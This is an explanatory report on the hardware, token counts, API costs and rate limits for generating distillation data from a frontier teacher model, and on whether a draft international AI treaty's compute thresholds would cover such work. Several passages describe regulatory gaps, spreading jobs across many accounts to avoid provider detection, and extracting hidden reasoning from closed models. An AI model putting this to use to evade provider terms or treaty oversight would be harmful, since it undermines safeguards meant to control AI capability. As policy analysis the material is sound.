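# Hardware needed to run a frontier teacher model for generating distillation data

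## Teacher models, their outputs and the limits on computing clusters

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. The usual method for language models is to send the teacher many questions, store its replies, and train the student to produce the same text when given the same questions. Because this method requires only the teacher's text, an outsider can attempt it over the internet. An older method trains the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, which requires access to the teacher's internals.

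A language model processes text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. A stored reply is called a trace, and a reasoning model's trace usually consists of long step-by-step working followed by an answer. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. It then writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This second phase is called decode. A mathematics question of a hundred tokens can lead to thousands of tokens of working, so decode takes most of the time in such jobs.

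Developers train and run AI models on GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that can do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training and running a model both use FLOP, but only training changes its parameters, or weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds. Proposals to limit AI by treaty rely heavily on this distinction between training and running a model.

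### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented example of a teacher model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released this reasoning model in January 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the parameters and run it. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to produce each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company then passed R1's style of reasoning on to six much smaller models.

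About 600,000 of the dataset's 804,745 samples are reasoning traces, mostly on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek collected questions with checkable answers, had its model write several replies to each, and kept only the correct ones. Where it could, it checked replies with simple rules, such as comparing a final number with the reference answer or running a program against its tests. For some of the remaining questions, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the reply with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long, unreadable paragraphs. The other 200,000 or so samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and DeepSeek reused some of them from DeepSeek-V3's training set.

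Guo and colleagues print a few of the traces in full. One is for a competition problem about the smallest value of a sum of square roots. The working starts with a picture of a path up a staircase, moves on to calculus, and reaches a short formula. It then includes a remark that this seems too simple, a check of the whole derivation, and the answer, 12. A tidy, textbook-style solution follows. The student trains on all of this text, including the hesitations.

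Training on such material is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on chosen examples. At every position in a trace the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure shifts the parameters so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. For a prompt x and a trace of tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity to minimise is

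L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

where p is the student's probability. The teacher enters this formula only through the words it left behind. Once the traces exist, nobody needs to run the teacher again.

DeepSeek trained each student for two to three epochs, or full passes through the dataset. Four of the students came from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama family, with 8 and 70 billion. Training used ordinary settings, with batches of 64, a limit of 32,768 tokens per sample, and lower learning rates for the larger models. DeepSeek reports that the students reason better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

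The reasoning traces came from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek used the same dataset to train the final R1, so the distillation data was nearly a by-product. A model can also learn from another model's outputs without anyone planning it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that their base model may have absorbed knowledge from those answers indirectly. An inspector who finds one model's phrasing in another's training data therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the distillation was deliberate.

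### Three ways to reach a teacher

The simplest way to get a teacher's outputs is through an API, which lets a customer's program send prompts over the internet and receive text back. Companies with strong models sell this access by the token and run the teacher on their own chips, so the customer needs no GPUs for this part of the work. But the provider can see every prompt and reply, and it decides what to return. Some providers withhold the raw reasoning and return a summary.

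Anyone can download a teacher with open weights and run it on chips they own or rent. No model provider reads the prompts or closes the account, and the operator gets the whole trace. However, the operator needs enough GPU memory to hold the weights and the working data for all the texts being generated at once. The choice of teachers is also narrower, since several leading developers do not release the weights of their strongest models.

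The main attraction of stealing a closed model's weights is that the model may be some way ahead of any public one as a teacher. The thief could also run it privately. The hardware problem would be much the same as with open weights, except that the thief may lack the software and documentation for running the model well.

### The draft agreement and its numbers

The amount of hardware each of these routes takes matters for proposals to limit AI computing as well as for cost. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superhuman AI to end in catastrophe if companies build it with present methods, published a model treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would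 stop AI from advancing toward systems far smarter than humans, chiefly by controlling chips and restricting some research.

The text is a proposal, not law. It says that the political will for it does not exist, and it describes its figures as guesses that need further study. It is still a good yardstick because a particular job can be compared with its numbers and definitions.

| Activity | Size | Consequence under the draft |
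|---|---|---|
| Training | below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval |
| Training | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve |
| Training | above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training | above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips together | more than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Chips must sit in a declared facility, open to inspection |

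Post-training means any training after a model's first large run. In the draft, the term also covers all further training of models that predate the agreement. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

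The memory limit of 1,280 GB equals the memory of sixteen standard H100s at 80 GB each, so a cluster of those chips reaches the memory and computing-power limits at the same size. Chips with more memory per unit of speed reach the memory limit first. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website If Anyone Builds It, limits only computing power. In the current text, Article V, which covers clusters, includes the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, but the memory limit appears only in the definitions. Memory matters at least as much as speed for running a large teacher, since R1's parameters alone, at one byte each, fill about half of the 1,280 GB.

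### Why writing traces does not count as training

The FLOP limits all depend on the term "training run", which in both versions means a computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, such as pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Generating traces does not change the teacher's parameters. It is inference (running a trained model), which does not count toward any of the thresholds, however long it goes on.

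In the R1 case, counting the compute used to generate the dataset would change little. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and about 4.3 billion tokens in the finished dataset, the total is roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about a thirtieth of the lowest threshold. Rejected replies would add to this, but DeepSeek would have had to discard some thirty tokens for each one it kept to reach that threshold.

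Scher and colleagues deliberately restrict new training and not inference, because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI services and partly because controls on inference would have to be more invasive. For example, they estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the prohibited level, so nobody could train such a model afresh under the agreement. But R1's weights are already public, and they concede in their notes to Article IV that it is not feasible to stop people from using openly released models, though they think it is feasible to stop large modifications of them.

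Article V has a similar gap. Chips below the cluster limit may stay outside declared facilities if their owners don't pool them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. A small cluster that only generates traces meets all three conditions.

The paper's notes justify the limit of sixteen chips with a calculation about training. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes a prohibited run on undeclared chips impractical. The notes give no matching figure for how much text the same chips could generate in a week. The other reasons given are that few individuals own that much hardware and that smaller clusters are harder to find. The paper allows that the limit might have to be lowered, perhaps to eight.

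Chips above the limit are subject to inspection, but inspectors would mainly look for training. They could connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does. This would do little to hinder generating distillation data, which is inference. The paper does mention one measure that would affect the API route, cutting off countries outside the agreement from models behind APIs.

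They acknowledge that checking what somebody does with an existing model is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought this tolerable, because it was not obvious that running the models of the time could speed up the creation of superintelligence. But they hold that controls must also cover inference once a model can substantially automate AI development. Models have become considerably more capable since August 2025.

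### Data generation in the research rules

The drafts mention the making of training data in one place, Article II's definition of "methods used to create frontier models", which lists architectures, optimizers, data curation and data generation, among other things. The earlier *Article VIII* on If Anyone Builds It counts improvements to such methods as restricted research if they would raise a model's capabilities or make AI development more efficient. On that wording, inventing a better way to generate traces would be restricted research, but it isn't clear that following DeepSeek's published recipe would be, since that may not improve any method.

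The definition is ambiguous about prompting a teacher to generate training data for a student. It excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, and gives prompting as an example. Prompting a teacher leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged, but the purpose is to change the student's.

The current Article VIII no longer uses the term, although Article II still defines it. Scher and colleagues now restrict improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI if these would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing that such systems require. They also restrict training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The more natural reading is that these rules do not cover distillation, because both clauses concern research into methods rather than the use of a known one. Either clause could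 still be stretched to include it, since distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less training.

The coalition's technical body could close this gap by redrawing the categories of restricted research, though the United States or China could veto the change. In urgent cases, the body's director could make immediate changes that last thirty days.

### Where the FLOP limits do apply

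The only training run in distillation is the student's. A standard estimate for training is six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek's samples average 5,355 tokens, which gives 4.3 billion tokens for the whole set and 8.6 to 12.9 billion over two to three passes. Training the 70-billion-parameter student therefore takes 3.6 to 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is the largest of the six runs, and it is still below the reporting threshold. It would take two and a half to four days on sixteen H100s at the speed assumed in the treaty. The smallest student needs only about 10²⁰ FLOP.

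Tripling the training data or the size of the student would be enough to move the run into the monitored band. The developer would then have to open all the training data to inspection, including the traces the teacher had already generated, and could use only techniques from an approved list.

It is less clear whether this should worry the designers of a treaty. Scher and colleagues regard models trained with around 10²² FLOP as harmless so far, given the algorithms of 2025. But a distilled Llama differs from a model trained from scratch at that scale. It starts from Meta's far larger pre-training run and gains some of the ability of a teacher trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the count for the new run includes only the last few 10²¹ FLOP. When the teacher is public, as R1 is, the student gives people hardly any ability they could not have had by downloading the teacher, apart from the convenience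 of a smaller model. There is more reason for concern when the teacher is closed or stolen, because the student may then run on untracked chips with abilities that nobody outside the original developer had before.

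## How many traces and tokens a distillation dataset takes

The hardware a teacher needs depends mainly on how many tokens it has to write, and a short formula gives that number:

generated tokens = (kept traces ÷ yield) × mean tokens per trace

Yield is the share of generated traces that the developer keeps after checking them. A developer who wants to end up with 300,000 traces and expects a 50% yield must generate 600,000. At 5,000 tokens each, that is 3 billion tokens.

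The mean trace length has to include discarded traces, since the teacher spent time generating those too. These are often longer, because a model that can't find an answer tends to keep generating until it hits a limit. A mean taken from a published dataset, which may contain only the traces that were kept, will probably be too low.

Prompt tokens need to be counted separately, because a token takes much less time to read in prefill than to write in decode. Prompts matter a great deal for agents that use tools but hardly at all for maths, where 800,000 questions of a hundred tokens each add up to 80 million tokens, against billions of tokens of working.

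### OpenR1-Math

DeepSeek did not release its reasoning traces, which numbered about 600,000, so other developers set out to recreate them. Hugging Face's progress report *Open R1* (2025) describes one attempt. The company had R1 write two answers, and sometimes four, to each of 400,000 maths problems. This took a few days on its own cluster and produced about 800,000 raw traces.

Hugging Face capped each trace at 16,000 tokens after finding that R1 could solve only 75% of the problems in under 8,000 tokens, and that most of the others needed the full 16,000.

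A program then compared the final answers with reference answers and found at least one correct trace for 55% of the problems. Some problems failed because the reference answer was missing or in a format the program couldn't read, so Hugging Face had Llama-3.3-70B judge a subset of the rejected problems, which recovered 28,000 of them. The finished dataset covers 220,000 problems.

The 55% is a share of problems, but the formula uses a share of traces. With two answers per problem, between 27.5% and 55% of traces could be correct, depending on how often both answers to a solved problem were right. A developer who keeps one correct trace per solved problem keeps 220,000 out of 800,000, or 27.5%, so using 55% in the formula would underestimate the teacher's work by half.

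Hugging Face trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on the part of the dataset that worked best, which covers 94,000 problems. This student scored 90.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 91.6% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. Both scored 40% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. On the 2024 edition, the new student scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's scored 43.3%, a gap of two questions out of thirty. DeepSeek reports 55.5% for its model on the 2024 edition, so scores depend on how the test is run. Still, the student trained on 94,000 problems came close to one trained on 800,000 samples, at least in maths and with a student that already specialised in it. The other 131,000 problems produced a weaker student, probably because many of them were easier.

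### How much developers throw away

Checking the answers may not be worth the effort. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than a thousand experiments on how to build reasoning datasets. In one, they generated 63,200 answers, used various methods to select 31,600 of them, and trained a student on each selection. For maths, the student trained on a random half scored 41.6 on average, and the one trained on a half verified by a GPT model scored 40.0. No method clearly beat keeping everything in any subject, so they kept everything, which makes the yield practically 1.

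"OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models" describes a final dataset of 1.2 million traces, with 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The dataset covers only about 75,000 questions, because the teacher answered each one sixteen times. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on it averaged 55.3 across twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, but it produced better students and needs far less memory than R1.

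At the other extreme, *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 7.5 million traces. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort. For each of 347,000 problems, it made eight attempts at each effort level with the ability to run Python code and eight without, or 48 in total. Du and colleagues kept 45% of the resulting 16.7 million attempts.

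But they had started with 826,000 problems. To find the hard ones, they ran the teacher sixteen times at low effort on every problem and dropped those it solved more than 80% of the time. With these attempts included, the teacher wrote at least 24 million traces, which lowers the yield to 31% or less. Yield also varied with the settings. On problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum, they kept about 69% of high-effort attempts with Python and 28% of low-effort attempts without it.

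*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generated 97,000 web research traces by having gpt-oss-120b attempt about 6,000 questions sixteen times each. Li and colleagues trained their main student on the 55,000 traces (56.7%) that ended in a correct answer. When they compared different selections, students trained only on correct traces scored 54.8% on a research test, those trained only on incorrect traces scored 55.1%, and those trained on a mixture scored 54.5%. They suggest that a failed search can still teach a student how to search.

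In their data, failed attempts made up 43% of the traces but 59% of the tool calls, because they averaged 71.7 calls each and successful attempts averaged 38.4. Estimating the workload from the successful traces alone would undercount the calls per attempt by more than a quarter.

### How many traces a student needs

In early 2025, two small, carefully chosen datasets described by Hugging Face made it seem possible that distillation needed very little data. The first, s1K, has 1,000 hard and varied maths questions with traces from Google's Gemini. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on s1K, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27%. Some of that lead came from adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it think longer. The second dataset, LIMO, produced strong maths results with 817 samples. The LIMO paper proposes that a model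 which has already learned the mathematics in pre-training needs only a few good examples to start using it.

A thousand traces of 8,000 tokens each come to only 8 million tokens. If a thousand traces were enough in general, there would be little reason to estimate the teacher's hardware needs.

In later experiments, larger datasets mostly gave better results. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports clear gains from 1,000 to 10,000 examples on tests that require knowledge as well as reasoning, even with examples picked at random. Scores were still rising at 500,000. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama student, 100,000 examples were enough to beat DeepSeek's own distilled Llama on three broad knowledge and science tests, although DeepSeek had used the same teacher and more data. So the choice of examples matters as well as their number. Guha and colleagues saw a similar rise in scores from 316 to 31,600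 examples with a 7-billion-parameter student, and their large dataset gave better results than LIMO or s1.1, a later version of s1K.

The small sets probably did so well because the test was narrow and the student already knew the mathematics. A student has more to learn in less familiar subjects. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) gives an example from chemistry, where a student's score on the trained tasks rose from 19.3 to 32.5 as the number of filtered traces grew from 50,000 to 360,000. Those traces came from a set of about 3 million questions. If the teacher attempted each question once, only 12% of its traces passed the filter.

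More answers to the same questions can help too. For questions about images, *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that going from one verified answer per question to eight raised the average score from 50.5 to 55.2, a small gain for eight times as many answers.

For agents, the gains from repeating tasks seem to run out sooner. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, started from 10,000 traces of models working at a computer terminal. When they enlarged the set by repeating the same tasks, scores stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 traces. When they had a model rewrite some of the tasks into thousands of new variants, scores kept rising over that range, and a 32-billion-parameter student gained 7.7 percentage points on a test of repairing software and 5 points on a test of terminal work. Of the five teachers they compared, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on these tests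 but produced the weakest student.

For a student with broad reasoning ability, a few hundred thousand traces is a reasonable size to plan for, and more would probably still help. Large companies use far more. The sequence lengths and counts in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) imply that NVIDIA fine-tuned that model on about 70 billion tokens. That total may include repeats and older data, so the teachers may have written much less for it.

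### How long a trace is

Two teachers can give answers of very different lengths to the same questions. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b answer 300,000 maths problems that a later version of R1 had already answered. R1's answers averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500. They then trained students on each model's traces for the 242,000 problems that both had solved. The students scored about equally well, so most of R1's extra length did not improve accuracy.

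Trace length also depends on the subject. For *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen model. Qwen's traces averaged 1,750 characters on easy arithmetic and 18,734 on graduate-level science, or very roughly 440 and 4,700 tokens. gpt-oss-120b's traces were about half as long overall, and students trained on them did at least as well as those trained on Qwen's in every matched comparison.

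Griot and colleagues had other models rewrite long traces, which cut the training text to between 12% and 30% of its original size, but students trained on the original traces were more accurate in every case. For one 9-billion-parameter student, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.4% with the gentler rewriting and to 81.7% with the harsher one. Shortening traces this way reduces computation only for the student, because the teacher has already generated the long version and the rewriting takes further computation. To reduce the teacher's computation, a developer needs a teacher that generates shorter traces in the first place.

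### Why agentic traces are longer

An agent is a model that uses tools. It runs a search, opens a file or executes a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each turn adds the model's reasoning, its instruction to the tool and the tool's output, which may be a whole web page or a long error log. All of this normally stays in the text the model reads before its next turn, so the trace keeps growing.

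*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) measured 1,170 traces in which a model searches the scientific literature and develops a research idea. The traces average 78,792 tokens and 104 tool calls, and the longest has 207,064 tokens. Their average length is about 22 times that of gpt-oss-120b's maths traces and five times that of R1's.

Most of that text may come from the tools. *SoFT* (2026) describes a collection of agentic traces with 53.6 million tokens, of which the teacher models wrote 7.3 million, or 14%. The true share was higher because the dataset's creators had removed the teachers' reasoning. If 14% also held for Guo's traces, the teacher would have written about 11,000 tokens per trace, which is less than R1 writes for an average maths problem. The remaining tokens in each trace count as prompt tokens in the sizing formula.

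How much text the teacher processes depends on the software. Guo's traces contain 33 model messages on average. If the text grows evenly and the teacher reprocesses all of it before each message, it processes about 1.3 million tokens per trace. Software that stores the intermediate results from earlier turns avoids most of this repeated processing, but needs memory to hold them.

The differences between kinds of agentic work are very large:

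- *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes 30,395 tool-use traces with a median of only 9,284 tokens, including the descriptions of the tools. They average about six tool calls each.
- Li and colleagues' teacher used about 52,000 tokens per question when they ran it on a research benchmark with the same search tools.
- Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, a programming dataset from February 2026, has 258,000 traces of up to 128,000 tokens, and 155,000 of them (60%) passed the software tests. Most are well below the maximum: dropping every trace that was over 64,000 tokens or lacked a finished code change removed only 16%, as *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports.
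- *3DCodeFactory* (2026) reports 5,045 traces of agents building three-dimensional scenes in code, with an average of 414 tool calls and a "cumulative" length of 1.09 million tokens. That figure may count text again each time the model rereads it.

The 5,045 traces in the last example total 5.5 billion tokens, about as many as a maths dataset with hundreds of thousands of traces. Counting traces or requests alone is therefore a poor way to estimate the size of an agentic job.

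### The standard job

A fixed example makes it easier to compare the hardware, cost and power of different routes. The standard job is a reasoning dataset of the OpenR1-Math type:

800,000 raw traces × 8,000 tokens = 6.4 billion generated tokens

The number of traces matches Hugging Face's raw output. The average of 8,000 tokens per trace is an assumption, but it lies between the 3,500 and 15,500 that Shmidman and colleagues measured and fits what Hugging Face reports about R1. If the three quarters of problems that R1 could solve in under 8,000 tokens took 5,000 on average, and the rest ran to the 16,000 cap, the mean would be 7,750.

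At a 50% yield, the standard job leaves 400,000 usable traces. The table shows how many billion tokens the teacher must generate to get that many if the yield or trace length is halved or doubled.

| Yield | Raw traces | 4,000 tokens each | 8,000 tokens each | 16,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,600,000 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 800,000 | 3.2 | **6.4** | 12.8 |
| 100% | 400,000 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

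Halving the yield adds as many generated tokens as doubling the trace length, but a lower yield also means more prompts, while longer traces take up more memory during generation. The choice of teacher alone can change the total more than fourfold. For 800,000 raw traces at the lengths Shmidman and colleagues measured, gpt-oss-120b would generate 2.8 billion tokens and R1 would generate 12.4 billion.

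An inspector with a copy of the finished dataset can count the traces and measure their length. The dataset won't include the discarded traces, so the inspector has to get the yield from the developer's generation logs or estimate it from similar datasets.

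## Buying the traces through an API

A buyer who gets the standard job's 6.4 billion tokens through an API needs only an ordinary computer, an account and a way to pay. At about four characters per token, the text takes up some 26 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Receiving it at 800,000 tokens a minute would use about 53 kilobytes per second of bandwidth, far less than a video call.

The buyer still needs chips to train the student, and perhaps to check answers. But an inspector who searches the buyer's premises won't find the hardware that ran the teacher, because it belongs to a company that also runs the model for other customers.

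### What the standard job costs

Providers charge separately for input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens (the reply), and output usually costs several times more. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on public sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies halve these prices for batch processing, in which the customer submits a large set of requests and waits for the results. Distillation rarely needs instant replies, so the batch price is more realistic.

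With prompts of a hundred tokens each, 800,000 requests contain 80 million input tokens. For Fable 5.2 at the batch price, with tokens counted in millions, the bill is

80 × $4 + 6,400 × $20 = $128,320

The prompts account for $320 of this. The table repeats the sum for other teachers.

| Teacher | Input / output price per million tokens | Standard job | Standard job, batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $256,640 | $128,320 |
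| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $256,640 | $128,320 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $128,320 | $64,160 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $64,160 | $32,080 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3,208 | $1,604 |
| MiniMax M3, hosted | $0.40 / $1.40 | $8,992 | not listed |

MiniMax M3 is the only open-weight model in the table. Its price comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, a product page where the hosting company LLMBase also advertises open models, and other hosts may charge more or less. The job costs about 29 times as much with Fable 5.2 as with MiniMax M3, or 14 times with the batch discount. Openness doesn't explain the whole gap, since Anthropic sells its small Haiku model for less than LLMBase charges for MiniMax M3. But Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple, high-volume work such as classification, so it may be a poor teacher of hard reasoning.

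These prices are falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $10 and $50 for the previous Fable model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. At the $75 per million output tokens that Anthropic still lists for the older Claude Opus 4.1, the standard job would cost $481,200.

The largest uncertainty is reply length. If replies averaged 3,500 tokens, as gpt-oss-120b's do, the Fable 5.2 batch bill would be about $56,000. At R1's average of 15,500, it would be about $248,000. An analyst with access to the invoices can resolve this, because the invoices show how many tokens the teacher generated.

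A raw trace from Fable 5.2 costs 16 cents at the batch price, so at a 50% yield each usable trace costs 32 cents. A thousand raw traces, as many as s1K contains, would cost $160.

### Agentic traces and prompt caching

For agents, the prompts can cost more than the replies. In an average *IdeaTrail* research trace, an agent could reread about 1.3 million tokens and write 11,000. At Fable 5.2's standard price, the rereading would cost $10.40 and the writing $0.44.

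Hardly anyone would pay that much, because providers offer prompt caching. They store the processed text between calls and charge less when a later call begins with the same text. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and 20 cents per million to reuse it. If every call comes before the stored text expires, the same trace costs about $1.50, and 100,000 of them cost about $150,000 instead of more than $1 million. Ignoring caching can make the estimate for an agentic job seven times too high.

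Tool fees may add to the cost. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches, so an agent that made all 104 of its tool calls through Anthropic's search would add about $1 per trace.

### How long one account would take

Providers also limit how fast each customer can use the API, and often how much each can spend. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three standard tiers. The times below are for Fable 5.2 at the standard price, with the account running nonstop at full speed.

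| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Output tokens per minute | Time for the standard job, ignoring the cap | Time until the account hits the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 100,000 | 44 days | 2.1 hours |
| Build | $1,000 | 300,000 | 15 days | 1.4 hours |
| Scale | $200,000 | 800,000 | 5.6 days | 4.3 days |

For a small customer, the spending cap matters far more than the speed limit. An account in the Build tier could run at full speed for less than an hour and a half, then have to wait until the first day of the next month. Even with the batch discount, $1,000 a month buys about 6,200 traces, and at that rate the standard job would take almost eleven years.

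An account in the Scale tier could finish the whole job within one month's spending cap at the batch price, but only about 78% of it at the standard price. Batch requests are limited by the number waiting in the queue, which is 500,000 in the Scale tier, rather than by tokens per minute. The speed of the queue depends on Anthropic's spare capacity.

Anthropic assigns tiers based on an organisation's usage history and standing. It may place new customers in an evaluation tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Any customer who needs more than the Scale tier allows has to arrange it with Anthropic's staff.

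OpenAI's rate limits are higher. In October 2026, they ranged from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the tier. If each request counted as 8,000 tokens, the standard job would take 4.4 days in the lowest paid tier and under three hours in the highest. But OpenAI counts each request as the larger of its estimated size and the maximum reply length the customer sets, so a maximum of 16,000 tokens would double these times.

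For batch jobs, OpenAI limits only the input tokens in the queue. The standard job's 80 million prompt tokens would fit at once in the middle tier's queue of 200 million, but a customer on the lowest tier would have to fill its queue of 3 million 27 times. Money is again the tighter limit, because OpenAI moves customers up the tiers as their total purchases grow and sets an approved monthly usage limit for each organisation.

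A buyer who runs the standard job with a frontier model on one account becomes a large customer by the provider's own measures. The job costs $100,000 or more and takes 800,000 requests, with about eighty output tokens for every input token. The provider can see all of this in its ordinary billing records. For Fable models, Anthropic also keeps the prompts and replies for 30 days by default, although some customers can opt out.

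Spreading the job over many small accounts would make each one look less unusual, but at the batch price it would take about 130 Build-tier accounts to finish in a month. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* mentions distillation campaigns with thousands of fake accounts, so providers already look for such groups. High spending alone is weak evidence of distillation, since a company that summarises legal documents or answers customers' emails can easily spend as much. A buyer who needs only a few thousand traces, or who uses a much cheaper model, may never stand out.

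### What closed providers withhold

Most of the cost of the standard job is for reasoning that the buyer may never see. Anthropic and OpenAI bill a model's reasoning as output, but neither returns it.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers can request a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, instead of the full text. The newest Claude models return no reasoning text unless customers ask for it. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, not the summary, so the price is the same either way. OpenAI also hides the reasoning and charges for it, but reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used. Customers can request a summary, though OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that an organisation may have to verify its identity first.

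OpenAI's documentation includes a sample bill for a reply of 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024, or 86%, are reasoning. If the same share held for the standard job, the buyer would never receive about 5.5 billion of the 6.4 billion tokens, but would still pay $221,000 for them at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price. The buyer would effectively pay $293 per million visible tokens instead of $40. One sample bill can't establish the usual share, but in hard mathematics the reasoning is normally many times longer than the answer.

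If a closed teacher reaches the customer's length limit while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning but receives an empty reply. OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. Hugging Face capped R1, an open model, at 16,000 tokens and still received the unfinished reasoning for problems that hit the cap.

Anthropic also tries to keep the reasoning out of the visible reply, so several of its current models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse requests to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic blocks many biology and cybersecurity questions sent to Fable 5.2 or redirects them to its Opus models, so a dataset on those subjects might not come from the teacher the buyer chose.

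The contracts restrict the buyer as well. Anthropic says its usage policy and terms of service prohibit illicit distillation, and OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A customer who breaks these terms risks losing the account. But the terms are private agreements and give an inspector no powers over anyone.

### What a student learns without the full trace

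How much the missing reasoning matters depends on what the buyer trains on instead. One of Griot and colleagues' student models lost only three to five points of accuracy when it trained on shortened traces, but the models that shortened them worked from the complete traces, and the shortening was meant to keep what a student would need. A provider's summary serves a different purpose and may leave out much more.

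*Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, October 2026) tested what a student model can learn when the teacher's internal reasoning is unavailable. The teachers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that the researchers treated as if they were closed. The students were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method builds each training example from several teacher replies about parts of a problem, while the simpler alternatives use a single explanation.

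The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 70.9 | 29.1 | 49.6 | 10.9 |
| An explanation of the answer | 72.1 | 33.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
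| One written explanation of all the steps | 75.3 | 36.9 | 55.4 | 13.8 |
| Reasoning that another model reconstructed | 75.4 | 39.5 | 57.1 | 16.7 |
| Stepwise-Querying | 79.3 | 40.1 | 59.9 | 18.4 |

With the same teacher, training the Qwen student on an explanation of the answer raised its MATH-500 score by 1.2 points, while the full Stepwise-Querying method raised it by 8.4. Across both teachers, both students and four tests, Stepwise-Querying beat the two kinds of single explanation and the untrained student in all 16 combinations, scoring 3.7 to 16.3 points above the untrained student. It beat all three methods from other research groups, including the reconstruction method in the table, in 14 of the 16.

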